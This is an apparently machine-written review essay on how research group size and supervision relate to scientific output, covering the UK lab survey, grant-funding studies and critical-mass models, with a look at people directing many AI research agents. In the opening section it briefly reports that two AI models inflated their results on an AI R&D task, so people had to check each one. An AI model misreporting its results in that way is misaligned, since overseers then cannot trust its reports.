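# Research group size, supervision and disruptiveness: the evidence and what it predicts for people directing AI research teams

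## Laboratories, author teams and the people who lead them

Most scientists work in groups. A senior scientist raises money, hires people and decides what they study, and those people write papers together, often with colleagues from other institutions. Sociologists and economists have long measured how the size of these groups relates to what they produce, and two of their findings are well known. A survey of UK laboratories found that laboratories under one head publish fewer papers per member as they grow. The other finding, which drew wide attention in 2019, is that large teams of authors tend to develop existing ideas while small ones more often displace them.

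These findings about a century of human research may also help to predict what a thousand running copies of an AI model would produce under one person's direction. Whether they do depends largely on why they hold for humans. A supervisor's limited time could matter just as much to a person directing AI copies, but the copies have no obvious equivalent of a student's need to build a career.

Researchers still ordinarily use far fewer than a thousand AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports 3.1 agent-workdays within the company for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers had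 an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Without human help, the agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the rise. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic, a rival company, ran nine copies of its model Claude in parallel on one problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the copies closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for a method tuned by people. Whole projects are harder for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The better attempt achieved 15% of that paper's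 gains, and both models inflated their results, so people had to check each one.

### Two units that are easy to confuse

A research group, or laboratory, consists of a principal investigator (PI) and the postdocs, students, technicians and other staff who work under that PI. The PI is the scientist who heads the group, sets its direction and is responsible for its work. An author team is the set of people named as authors on one paper, who may come from one research group or many. A human lead directs AI researchers as a PI directs a research group. An AI instance is one running copy of an AI model that does research tasks.

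A laboratory of 30 people might publish ten papers with three authors each in one year, and a single paper that all 30 sign in the next. The research group stays the same size, but the author team grows from three to 30 and output falls from a third of a paper per member to a thirtieth. Anyone who sorts papers by the number of authors will count the laboratory as a small team in the first year and a large team in the second. Very large author teams extend far beyond any one laboratory. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025) notes that the mapping of the human genome involved more than 2,800 researchers from six countries, and work on gravitational waves over 3,500 authors from 18 countries.

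A finding about one unit therefore does not transfer automatically to the other. Even if large author teams seldom overturn the ideas in their field, a large laboratory might still do so, because its PI can divide it into teams of three. And if large laboratories publish fewer papers per member, we still would not know whether a paper with 30 authors was a poor use of 30 people. A human lead of AI instances also has to decide how many to run and, separately, how to group them. For example, 900 instances could work on 300 projects in teams of three, or all on one project.

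Some AI systems fit neither description well. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents from several model families that choose their own directions, collaborate and build up a shared literature without a central coordinator. Across 12 construction problems and two further case studies, the agents obtained new results on five problems. This looks more like a small scientific field than a laboratory. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026), the agents assess one another's work and can stop or redirect an investigation, which would usually be the PI's job in a human laboratory. When a first experiment agreed with their predictions but repeated reference measurements showed a drifting signal, the agents treated the result as inconclusive and revised the measurement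 protocol. It is much less clear how far the evidence on PIs applies to such systems than to a person who hands out tasks to instances.

*Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) provides the best measurement of how many people who work in a laboratory are named on its publications. Ross, Glennon and colleagues used university payroll records, which show who drew wages from which grant, to reconstruct 9,778 research groups, each centred on a PI. They linked each group to the articles and patents that acknowledged its grants or listed one of its members. The groups employed 128,859 people between 2013 and 2016 and produced 39,426 journal articles. Only 16.97% of those people appeared as an author or inventor on anything published from 2014 to 2016. The share was 45.70% for faculty, 25.17% for postdocs, 18.69% for graduate students and 8.63% for research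 staff, the largest category.

These figures probably understate how many people eventually become authors, because the period was short and someone hired late in 2016 had almost no chance of being named on a paper within it. Even so, at a rate of 17%, only about five people in a laboratory of 30 would be named as authors. An analyst who knew the laboratory only from its papers would mistake it for a group of five with very high output per person. Some of the gap is legitimate, since not everyone on a grant does work that merits authorship, but some people are left out unfairly. In a survey of 2,660 scientists by Ross and colleagues, 42.95% of women and 37.81% of men reported being excluded from authorship, and respondents said that the rules for credit were often unclear and that senior investigators often decided them.

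### Where the evidence comes from

The science of science is the quantitative study of how researchers organise their work and what comes of it. Researchers in the field mostly use records made for other purposes, the largest of which are publication and citation databases. The 2019 work on small teams drew on 44 million articles, more than 600 million citations, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. Such databases cover whole fields over many decades, but they list only the people named as authors. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, follows the usual practice of measuring team size by the number of names on the byline, but explicitly notes that this may not match the number of people in the wider project.

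Studying laboratories requires other sources. Payroll records identify everyone on a grant, and staff surveys can establish who works under a given PI. These sources match the research group as defined above much more closely, but they cover fewer places and shorter periods. The payroll data come from 36 participating universities, and surveys cover only the people who respond.

Neither kind of record shows who did what on a given paper. Contribution statements, in which authors declare their roles, partly fill that gap. *Nature* and *PNAS* allowed them from the early 2000s, and by 2020 more publishers had adopted standard lists of roles. Pei and colleagues point out that the statements are self-reported, that the senior or corresponding author often decides their content, and that only some journals carry them. Their own method uses the source files of papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting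 system common in mathematics and physics. Authors define personal shortcuts, called macros, and tend to reuse them, so a macro from someone's earlier papers suggests that this person helped to write the new one. When checked against 469 self-reported contributions, the method was right in 87% of the cases where it identified a writer, and it found 71% of the writers. It works only where equations matter, and it probably undercounts newcomers, who have no earlier papers to match.

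### The growth of author teams

Bylines have grown longer by almost any measure. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that the mean number of authors per publication, across several fields combined, rose from four in 1991 to about eight in 2024. The median rose only from three to five, so much of the increase in the mean comes from a minority of papers with very long author lists. Papers with more than 20 authors are still rare, but their share across six fields rose from 0.41% in 2010–2014 to 0.97% in 2023–2025, according to *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026). Single-author papers have become uncommon in many fields. Pei and colleagues cite a fall in their share from nearly 80% in the 1960s to 50% in sociology, 26% in economics and 7% in computer science by the 2010s.

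The trend has exceptions. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that *PLOS ONE* papers whose first author was not a native English speaker averaged 6.54 authors in 2022 and 6.06 in 2025. Papers whose first author was a native speaker showed no such fall. The fall coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, which might replace a co-author who had helped with the English, but the timing alone cannot establish that the tools caused it.

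Astronomy has the longest series, and its trend in output per person depends on how output is counted. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) reports that the average astronomy paper had close to one author until about 1960 and about ten in 2025. From the nineteenth century to 2025, the number of papers in a year divided by the number of people who wrote them fell from over 2 to 0.3. With ten authors per paper, 0.3 papers per author means that the average author signed about three papers in 2025, up from about two in the nineteenth century. Pages per author peaked at about 8 in 1977 and fell to 4 in 2025. Anyone who claims that people in large groups produce less has to say which of these quantities they mean.

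### Elasticity

To compare groups of different sizes, researchers often fit the formula

output = a × size^b

in which a is a constant that sets the general level of output. The exponent b is the elasticity. If b is 1, output grows in proportion to size, and if b is below 1, doubling the size less than doubles the output. Two invented laboratories, each with 10 members and 10 papers a year, show the difference when they grow to 20 members:

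- With b = 1, output rises to 20 papers, which is still 1 per member.
- With b = 0.7, output rises to about 16 papers, or 0.81 per member.

The second laboratory publishes more than before, but less per head. Both are true whenever the elasticity is between 0 and 1, though it is easy to quote only one. The exponent b also shows how much one more member adds, which is roughly b times the current average output per head, or 70% of it here. Whether that is worth having depends on what the member costs, which differs greatly between a postdoc and an AI instance.

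Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line with slope b, which researchers estimate from data. The estimate holds for the range of sizes in the data. With b = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in size would multiply output by about 126, but if the largest laboratory in a survey has 40 members, researchers cannot tell from the survey whether the line stays straight up to a thousand members.

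### Why size may not be the cause

A correlation between laboratory size and output does not show that size caused the difference in output, because PIs are not assigned staff at random. An able PI publishes well, wins grants, hires more people and attracts better students, so part of the apparent effect of size is an effect of the PI. The distortion can be large. Suppose that b is 0.7 for every laboratory, but that PIs with 20 members are good enough to get twice the output that PIs with 10 members would get from a group of the same size. Their laboratories will then publish about 3.2 times as much as those with 10 members, and a simple comparison will give an elasticity of 1.7. A reader would wrongly conclude that output per person rises as a laboratory grows, although it falls in every laboratory.

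Differences between fields can bias the estimated effect of laboratory size in either direction. If laboratories are large in a field where each paper takes years of shared work on an instrument, and small in a field of short papers, then pooling the two makes large laboratories look unproductive even if size has no effect within either field. The same problem affects comparisons of author teams. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, papers with more than 20 authors made up 3.80% of recent work in physics and astronomy, against 0.97% across all six fields, so comparing very large teams with the rest partly compares physics and astronomy with other fields. Timing also matters, because a laboratory that hires five students grows immediately but publishes hardly any more papers for a year or two.

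Researchers can partly correct for selection by comparing papers from the same field and year or by following one laboratory as it grows. They can also use author fixed effects, which compare papers by the same person and so remove stable differences between people. According to the University of Chicago, the 2019 work on small teams found the same pattern after controlling for publication year, topic or author. Small teams are therefore unlikely to simply contain more original people. But scientists may still choose team size to suit the question. A scientist may write up an odd idea alone and call in nine colleagues for a problem that everyone already knows is important. In that case, the choice of question determines both the size of the team and how disruptive the paper is.

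Randomly assigning group sizes would settle much of this, but few PIs would let an experimenter decide how many people they employ. With AI instances, the obstacle is mostly money, and not much is needed. Anthropic paid about $22 per hour of research by a Claude copy, including training costs. At that price, a human lead could give the same problem to groups of three, 30 and 300 copies of the same model and compare the results.

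## How output per member changes as a laboratory grows

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker surveyed UK biologists and found that laboratories publish fewer papers per member as they grow (*Research groups*, 2015). They emailed 2,849 academics in October 2012 and October 2013 and asked each how many postdocs, PhD students, technicians and other staff worked in the group, counting part-time staff as fractions of a person. They then searched a publication database for each PI's name and address. Because this search would have missed papers by people who had moved, they kept only the 398 PIs who replied and had spent the previous five years at the same university.

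The groups had 7.3 people on average, including the PI, and ranged from 1 to 31. A typical group included three PhD students and two postdocs. The average group published 22 papers in five years, though the totals ranged from 0 to 177.

Cook and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of papers published with respect to group size is 0.57. A group with twice as many people therefore publishes about 48% more papers (2^0.57 ≈ 1.48), or about 26% fewer per member (1.48/2 = 0.74). The standard error is 0.06, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.69 for the elasticity, or 37% to 61% more papers when the group is twice as large.

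A laboratory's size poorly predicts what it will publish. Size explains less than 20% of the variance in the number of papers and about 2% of the variance in the average impact factor of the journals they appear in (roughly, how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles).

Cook and colleagues describe papers, impact factor and citations as all showing diminishing returns because all three slopes are below 1, but this is misleading for impact factor and citations. Those two are averages per paper, so their slopes would be zero if size made no difference, and the actual slopes of 0.10 and 0.12 mean that papers from larger groups did very slightly better. If a group twice the size publishes 48% more papers and each attracts about 9% more citations a year, the group gets roughly 61% more citations in total. Citations per member therefore fall by about 19%, somewhat less than papers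 per member.

### A straight line fits as well as a curve

A second analysis in the same paper changes the meaning of the first. Cook and colleagues removed the PI from the count of members and fitted a straight line to the raw numbers:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members besides the PI)

The line gives these values:

| Members besides the PI | People including the PI | Papers in five years | Papers per head |
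|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 23.4 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 16 | 38.6 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 31 | 67.1 | 2.2 |

Output per head nearly halves between the first row and the last, even though each additional member adds the same 1.9 papers. The average falls because every group also has 10.1 papers that do not depend on the number of members. The simplest interpretation is that these papers are the PI's contribution, about as much as five members add (10.1/1.9 = 5.3), and that a larger group spreads this contribution over more people.

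If elasticity is constant at 0.57, output per head keeps falling towards zero as the group grows, whereas on the straight line it levels off at 1.9 papers because the PI's share becomes negligible. On the straight line, elasticity also rises with group size. Growing from 4 people to 8 adds 48% to output, from 8 to 16 adds 65%, and from 16 to 32 would add 79%. The figure of 0.57 therefore mostly describes the small groups that made up most of the survey, and applying it to a laboratory of 30 would probably overstate the loss in output per head from further growth.

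Cook and colleagues tested whether later members contribute less than earlier ones by adding a squared term to the linear model, but the fit hardly improved (the log likelihood rose by 0.54, when a conventional test requires about 1.9). An exponential curve hardly improved the fit either. Within the survey's range, that curve is almost straight. It gives about 64 papers for 30 members besides the PI, compared with 67 on the line. At 1,000 members, it would give 313 papers and the line 1,910, so extrapolations far beyond the survey's range depend heavily on which model is used.

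These tests could still have missed a bend in the relationship between group size and output. They assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The mean was 22 papers, but the standard deviation of 18.8 implies a variance of about 353, 16 times as large. Differences in group size account for only a small part of this excess. In data this noisy, a moderate decline in what each new member adds would be hard to detect, particularly with so few large groups. The survey is compatible with a constant average contribution per member as groups grow, but it does not rule out some loss of efficiency.

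### Is a PI worth five members?

This interpretation was disputed during peer review, according to the reviewers' comments in PeerJ's *Review History* (2015). An early draft stated that PIs were five times as productive as the average group member. The second reviewer objected that a PI is usually a co-author on the members' papers, while the members are not necessarily co-authors on the PI's. Students and postdocs may also do more of the work on a paper than the PI who supervises it. Counting papers by name can therefore credit the PI for work that others did.

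The other reviewer, David Currie, pointed out that the survey has no postdocs or students working without a PI. The slope measures how much more a PI and a student publish together than a PI alone. If PIs do less research of their own as they take on students, the slope understates what the students contribute. For example, the line gives about 29 papers for a PI with ten other members, of which 10 appear to come from the PI and 19 from the members. If supervision leaves the PI time for only three, the members must account for 26. Cook and colleagues partly accept this in the published paper, writing that they cannot determine the PI's contribution in larger groups.

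The second reviewer also distrusted the elasticity. Cook and colleagues had added one to every paper count so that they could take logarithms even for groups with no papers, and the reviewer thought this would bias the result. In practice it matters little, because only one group had no papers, and the elasticity is 0.62 if that group is dropped and nothing is added. The reviewer thought the straight line was a much better model and clearly showed that diminishing returns came from the PI's larger contribution.

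Grant reports in *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* that the preprint by Cook and colleagues put the ideal laboratory at 10 to 15 members, because impact factor and citations seemed to stop rising at about that size. Currie objected that a conclusion about impact factor depended on a few very large groups. Cook and colleagues transformed the data to reduce the influence of those groups, and the version published after review names no ideal size.

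### The cost of a member

Small groups publish more papers per head, but not necessarily more per pound, because a PI costs more than a student. Let a PI cost 1 and every other member cost c. A group with x members besides the PI costs 1 + cx and, on the straight line, publishes 10.1 + 1.9x papers. If c is 1.9/10.1, or about 0.19, cost and output rise in the same proportion, so groups of any size publish the same number of papers per pound. If c is higher, small groups publish more per pound, and if it is lower, large groups do.

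If a member costs half as much as a PI, a PI with three members produces 6.3 papers for each PI salary spent, and a PI with 15 members produces 4.5. If a member costs a tenth as much, the larger group produces more for each PI salary spent, with 15.4 papers compared with 12.2.

Cook and colleagues found almost the same threshold by relating the logarithm of papers to the logarithm of cost. When a member cost 20% as much as a PI, the slope was 1.0, meaning that papers rose in proportion to cost. When a member cost 10% as much, the slope was 1.5, meaning that larger groups produced more papers for the money. They thought a UK PI was unlikely to cost more than five times as much as the average postdoc or PhD student, so they recommended that funders pay for more PIs with small groups. An AI instance might well cost less than 20% as much as a PI.

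The recommendation assumes that a newly hired PI would be as productive as the existing ones. Cook and colleagues concede that hiring more PIs would probably lower the average quality of PIs, and that some kinds of science may need a large group. The calculation also leaves out what laboratories produce besides publications, such as teaching, patents and people trained for other careers.

### Weaknesses of the survey

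The survey covers 398 of the 2,849 academics contacted, which is 14%, although the paper gives the figure as 10%. Neither figure is the response rate, because the 398 exclude people who replied but had recently changed university. Currie asked for the raw rate during review, but the published paper does not report it. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that PIs with small or unproductive groups may have been less willing to answer. If the PIs who did not answer mainly led small, unproductive groups, the small groups in the sample are more productive than small groups in general, and the survey overstates the decline in output per member as groups grow.

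Timing is a more serious problem, because the PIs reported their group size on a single day near the end of the five years in which the papers appeared. A PI who had 12 people for four years but only four on the day of the email appears to run a very productive small group, while one who had just hired eight people appears to run an unproductive large one. Random errors of this kind flatten the fitted line and raise its intercept, which makes the PI's contribution look larger and the members' contributions look smaller.

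The distortion could be large. The standard deviation of reported group size was 4.5. If a group's size on the survey day was typically two people above or below its five-year average, the standard correction raises the slope from 1.9 to about 2.4 papers per member and lowers the intercept from 10.1 to about 7. A PI would then be worth three members instead of five, and small groups would lose their advantage once a member cost less than a third of a PI. Nobody knows how large the error is, but groups that depend on short grants and student places surely change a good deal in five years.

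The survey also counts only papers that bear the PI's name, which could bias the estimate in either direction. A paper with the PI as a minor co-author counts in full, and the average paper had 9.3 authors, many of them presumably from other groups. Cook and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only papers with the PI as first or last author, the usual positions for a project's leader in biology. These were about half of the papers, and the elasticity was almost unchanged at 0.56.

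Cook and colleagues could not make a similar check for papers that members published without the PI. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, used payroll records from 72 US university campuses to find everyone who worked on a PI's grants, then looked up what they published. When a laboratory's funding rose, most of the extra papers did not include the PI as an author. If the same is true in Britain, Cook and colleagues missed part of what additional members produced, and probably a larger share in large groups. But Sattari and colleagues count everything these people wrote, including work in other laboratories after they had left, and much of that would not ordinarily count as the original group's output.

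### Grant size and output

Grants provide another way to study the question, because they mostly pay for people. Sattari and colleagues found that employees accounted for 68% of a laboratory's direct spending and three quarters of each additional $100,000. But money is only a rough measure of group size, since some fields need expensive equipment and larger laboratories employ a different mix of staff.

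Jeremy Berg, director of the US National Institutes of Health's general medical sciences institute (NIGMS), grouped 2,938 investigators by annual NIH funding and counted the papers linked to their grants from 2007 to mid-2010 (NIGMS, 2010). The median number of papers rose with funding up to about $700,000 a year and then declined. Two months later, Berg plotted each investigator separately in a post collected in NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity* (2016). The correlation between funding and papers was only 0.14, and he now described a plateau rather than a peak. Cook and colleagues note that Berg never tested whether the maximum was statistically significant.

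Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers with much smaller grants from the country's natural sciences council. A 1% increase in funding was associated with 0.40% more papers in animal biology, 0.39% more in ecology and evolution, and 0.84% more in chemistry. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers on any measure.

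Fortin and Currie's results give only mixed support to their conclusion that funders should give many small grants. The elasticities of citations with respect to funding were 0.76, 0.73 and 1.14, none significantly different from 1. When they excluded researchers with the smallest grants, below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, the elasticity of papers was 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry. Output above these cut-offs therefore appears to rise about in proportion to funding, though they chose the cut-offs by eye.

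Their best argument for small grants concerns exceptional papers. If one researcher has twice the average grant and another has the average, the first researcher's most cited paper should attract 58% more citations. But the same money could fund two researchers with average grants, and either might write the better paper. Output varies so much between people that the pair's most cited paper would do better on average than the well-funded researcher's, which had 14% fewer citations.

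Later NIH analyses examined how an investigator's output changes with funding. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, an opinion article in the journal *eLife*, cites figures showing that an investigator's first standard grant, worth $200,000 a year, yields about five papers and a third grant only about one more. It also argues that returns are greatest at about $400,000 per investigator per year, including overheads, which is the level at which one more dollar adds most to citation-weighted output. Output per dollar must peak at a higher level of funding, because it keeps rising for as long as the next dollar adds more than the average dollar has. The NIH announced a cap on grants per investigator in May 2017 and cancelled it a month later.

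Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington criticised the reasoning behind the cap in Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"*. The NIH had compared different investigators, and grant panels try to favour the more able ones. His example has three investigators, each of whom converts money into research at a constant rate. The most able gets the most funding and converts it at four times the rate of the least able. Moving any money from that person to the others would reduce total output, even though a curve drawn through the three flattens at the top and so seems to support doing it.

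Bergstrom also notes that an investigator with one grant who receives two more will not usually reach the average output of people who already hold three. Similarly, the UK survey's figure of 1.9 papers per member probably overstates what a given laboratory would gain from growing. Counting staff on a single day biases the figure in the opposite direction, and there is no way to tell from the survey which bias is larger.

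Studies that follow the same people over time avoid much of the problem, and they find small effects. Canadian researchers whose grants increased did not, on average, publish more afterwards. Sattari and colleagues compared each laboratory with itself in other years and found about 0.8 more papers for each additional $100,000, over half of them in the third year after the money arrived. The average laboratory had about $362,000 a year in direct spending, and everyone who had ever been on its payroll together published 27 papers a year. An extra $100,000 would therefore raise spending by more than a quarter but papers by only about 3%. That percentage is probably too low for the laboratory's own work, because many of the 27 papers are unconnected with it. Without the comparison over time, papers were strongly related to funding that arrived in later years, as expected if successful laboratories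 attract more money.

### Larger samples and other units

The largest recent study of laboratory size seems at first to contradict the UK survey. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, linked 78,802 US faculty members to 1.6 million publications. They conclude that faculty at prestigious universities publish more mainly because they have more funded students and postdocs, and they expect output to rise in proportion to added labour.

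Zhang and colleagues' data fit the straight line quite well. In the 12 disciplines where faculty usually publish with a research group, faculty averaged 1.92 papers a year, of which 0.74 (39%) had no group member as a co-author. In the UK survey, the 10.1 papers that do not depend on group size are 46% of the average PI's output. The two shares are defined differently, but both suggest that a large part of a PI's output does not grow with the number of members. Zhang and colleagues also found that output per group member was about the same at prestigious universities, where groups are larger, as elsewhere. If each member's output is constant and the PI's own papers are fixed, each new member adds the same number of papers, but total output grows less than in proportion to group size.

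However, their method could hardly have detected unproductive members. They had no staff lists, so they counted as group members the non-faculty co-authors who shared a professor's address, which left out anyone who published nothing. In Ross and colleagues' payroll data, only 17% of the people employed appeared on a publication or patent within three years, which suggests that there are many such unpublished members. If large laboratories had a larger share of them, output per person employed would fall as laboratories grew, while output per counted member stayed the same.

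Zhang and colleagues' most convincing comparison is of 778 professors who changed university in mid-career. Three to four years later, those who moved to departments with more funded labour had about 0.9 more group members than similar professors who moved to departments with less. This is good evidence that the supply of students and postdocs determines group size, but it does not show how many papers the extra members added.

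Smaller studies disagree. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, includes 12 studies of research teams that each reach a single conclusion. Three found increasing returns to size, three found constant returns, three found diminishing returns, two found that output per person rises and then falls, and one was unclear. The review in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports a common finding that groups need about five to eight members to work well. In the UK survey, output per head is highest in the smallest groups, so there is no sign of such a threshold.

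Size has a different effect when the unit is a whole university. In the first review, 13 studies of universities and institutes each reached a single conclusion, and nine of these found increasing returns. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) compared the staff of Italian universities field by field and found mostly constant returns, with increasing returns in 18 fields. A university usually grows by hiring more people who can lead research, whereas a laboratory adds members under the same PI. If output per head falls in laboratories because the PI has less time for each member, it should not fall in a university that adds PIs as it adds other staff. Most of these studies found no such fall.

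## Why output per member falls

When a laboratory doubles in size and publishes less per head, the PI's contribution may be spread over more people, communication may be taking up more of everyone's time, the new members may be less experienced, or the fall may come from how researchers measured output. Each explanation calls for a different response, from hiring more PIs to doing nothing. The quantitative studies reviewed in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* did not try to separate these causes. We can still work out what each one predicts and compare that with the data.

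### What each explanation predicts

If output per member falls because the PI's contribution is spread over more people, each new member still adds as much as the last, as on the straight line that fits the UK survey. Time spent on communication would instead make each new member add less than the last. Two people have one link between them, ten have 45 and 30 have 435. If everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague, each person has 35.5 hours left for research in a group of ten, 25.5 in a group of 30 and none in a group of 81. Communication also brings benefits, so output per head may rise before it falls. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (2019) describes shared information raising output per person in small groups until there are more channels than people can attend to. If communication is the cause,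 dividing a large group into teams that rarely need to talk to each other should recover most of the lost output.

A third possibility is that larger groups contain a higher share of junior staff. In the UK survey, Cook and colleagues estimated that each postdoc added 3.48 papers over five years and each PhD student 1.53. If a group grew and postdocs went from half to a quarter of its combined postdocs and students, the average contribution would fall from 2.5 papers to 2.0, although nobody had become less productive. If this were the whole explanation, output per member would not fall with size among groups with the same mix of staff. The gap between postdocs and students may be smaller than these figures suggest, because it was not statistically significant when Cook and colleagues counted only papers with the PI as first or last author.

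Measurement and selection could produce almost any pattern, but the most obvious kind of selection, able PIs attracting more staff, would hide a fall in output per member. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey to estimate how much researchers differ in productivity. Professors at about 150 US institutions said how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Within a major field, researchers at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th, or 29 times after allowing for narrower fields and other differences. The more productive researchers also had more funding and research time on average. Bertolotti and colleagues consider this spread a plausible upper bound because it relies on hypothetical choices and people's beliefs about themselves. Even a small part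 of the spread could outweigh any effect of group size.

Selection can create a fall in output per member only in less obvious ways, such as when unproductive small groups don't answer a survey. That kind of fall should shrink or vanish when researchers count staff differently or follow the same laboratory over time.

### A model of links between people

The best-known mathematical treatment of communication in research groups comes from two physicists. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, started from the idea that a group's strength depends on its members and also on the links between them. In the notation of Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Statistics of statisticians*, the strength of a group of N people is

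S = Na + ½N(N−1)b

where a is the average strength of an individual, including the effects of equipment, teaching load and outside collaborators, and b is the average value of a working link between two people. The term ½N(N−1) is the number of pairs.

Suppose each member adds 10 to a group's strength (a = 10) and each link between two members adds 1 (b = 1). A group of five has 10 links and a strength of 50 + 10 = 60, or 12 per member. A group of ten has 45 links and a strength of 100 + 45 = 145, or 14.5 per member. Doubling the group multiplies its strength by about 2.4, because the number of links grows much faster than the number of members.

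This cannot continue for long, since nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues. Above some size, N_c, Kenna and Berche assume that the group splits into K subgroups of M people each. Members keep their links within a subgroup, and each pair of subgroups has a single link worth c:

S = Na + ½N(M−1)b + ½K(K−1)c

Suppose the limit is ten people and c is 5. If 20 people could all keep up with one another, their strength would be 390, or 19.5 per head. If they split into two subgroups of ten, they have 200 from individuals, 90 from links within the subgroups and 5 from the link between them, for a total of 295. That is 14.75 per head, hardly more than in a single group of ten. Forty people in four subgroups reach 610, or 15.25 per head.

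Strength per head does not fall at any of these sizes. In the model, links add value and have no drawbacks, so reaching the limit only stops the gains. The model can produce a fall if a group breaks into pieces much smaller than the limit. For example, 12 people who split into two groups of six have a strength of 155, or 12.9 per head, which is less per head than ten people had together. But the version that Kenna and Berche fitted to data consists of two straight lines that must meet at N_c, so it cannot show a sudden drop. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* wrongly describes their result as an inverted U. In almost every field, they found a rise followed by a plateau or a slower rise.

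### Fitting the model to UK assessment scores

To estimate the limit in each field, Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise. Expert panels had graded the work that each university submitted in each subject, from four stars for world-leading research down to unclassified. England's funding formula paid seven times as much for four-star work as for two-star work, three times as much for three-star work, and nothing for the rest. Kenna and Berche turned these weights into a quality score:

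s = (% four-star) + 3/7 (% three-star) + 1/7 (% two-star)

A group with 20% of its work at four stars, 40% at three and 30% at two would score 20 + 17.1 + 4.3 = 41.4. The study treated s as strength per head, plotted it against the number of staff submitted, and fitted two joined lines with different slopes. The point where the slope changes is the estimate of N_c.

| Field | Groups | Size at which the slope changes (N_c) | Critical mass (N_c/2) | Variance explained |
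|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 12.5 ± 1.8 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% |
| Biology | 51 | 21 ± 4 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 54% |
| Physics | 42 | 25 ± 5 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% |

Kenna and Berche found no change of slope in pure mathematics, where people often work alone. The smallest group had four members, so they concluded that any limit must be four or lower.

Kenna and Berche derive their critical mass, N_c/2, by asking which groups a funder should add people to. A newcomer to a group smaller than N_c brings individual strength and new links with its members, and the larger the group, the more links the newcomer brings. A newcomer to a very large group brings roughly the average strength of its members. The two contributions are equal when the smaller group has N_c/2 members, so a funder who wants to raise the total should add people to groups between N_c/2 and N_c. Quality does not jump when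 a group passes N_c/2. Kenna and Berche also call groups below this size vulnerable to extinction, but they derived the threshold from the slopes and did not track which groups closed.

The factor of a half holds only if quality stops rising once a group grows past the limit. In applied mathematics, quality kept rising by about 0.4 points per additional member. The estimates in *Statistics of statisticians* imply that an applied mathematics group needs about ten members, rather than six, before a newcomer adds as much as they would to a group of 30.

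The evidence for a sharp limit is also weak. In applied mathematics, a smooth logarithmic curve explains 72.8% of the variance, against 74.2% for the two lines. In statistics, a cubic curve fits slightly better than the lines. In computer science, three candidate limits, at about 11, 33 and 49 people, fit almost equally well. Kenna and Berche prefer the lines because the lines can be interpreted, and they attribute the three limits to different kinds of computer science. They may be right, but gradually diminishing gains would produce much the same data.

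Statistics was the only field in which quality fell with size among large groups. The fall depended heavily on the largest entry, a joint submission by Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities. Kenna and Berche removed it because they did not consider it one cohesive group, and quality among large groups then no longer changed with size.

It is harder to tell whether links cause the rise in quality at all. Good departments attract good people and grow, which would also make size and quality rise together. Kenna and Berche reply that quality should then keep rising with size until it reaches the maximum score, but it levels off much earlier. Their reply rules out only the simplest kind of selection. If able researchers seek out strong departments but care little whether they have 40 people or 80, recruitment would produce a plateau too. The data include department sizes and quality scores but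 don't measure who talked to whom.

The same problem affects the explanation of exceptional departments in *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015). Lancaster submitted 26 physicists and came top for quality, while Cambridge submitted about 141. Berche and colleagues suggest that departments like Lancaster's, just above the limit, do well because their members communicate unusually well, but good hiring could equally explain their results.

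A "group" in these papers is everyone a university submitted in one subject. Berche and colleagues note that these were usually permanent staff, and that the definition does not suit countries such as Germany, where groups form around one senior professor. The figure of 21 for biology therefore refers to a department in which many members may run their own laboratories. It is not an estimate of how many students and postdocs one PI can supervise. It also does not predict how many papers they would write, because the scores measure quality.

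### The Ringelmann effect

In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, published measurements of people pulling on a rope. The more people pulled together, the less each contributed. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect and usually give two reasons for it. People try less hard when nobody can see their share of the work (social loafing), and they fail to pull at the same moment.

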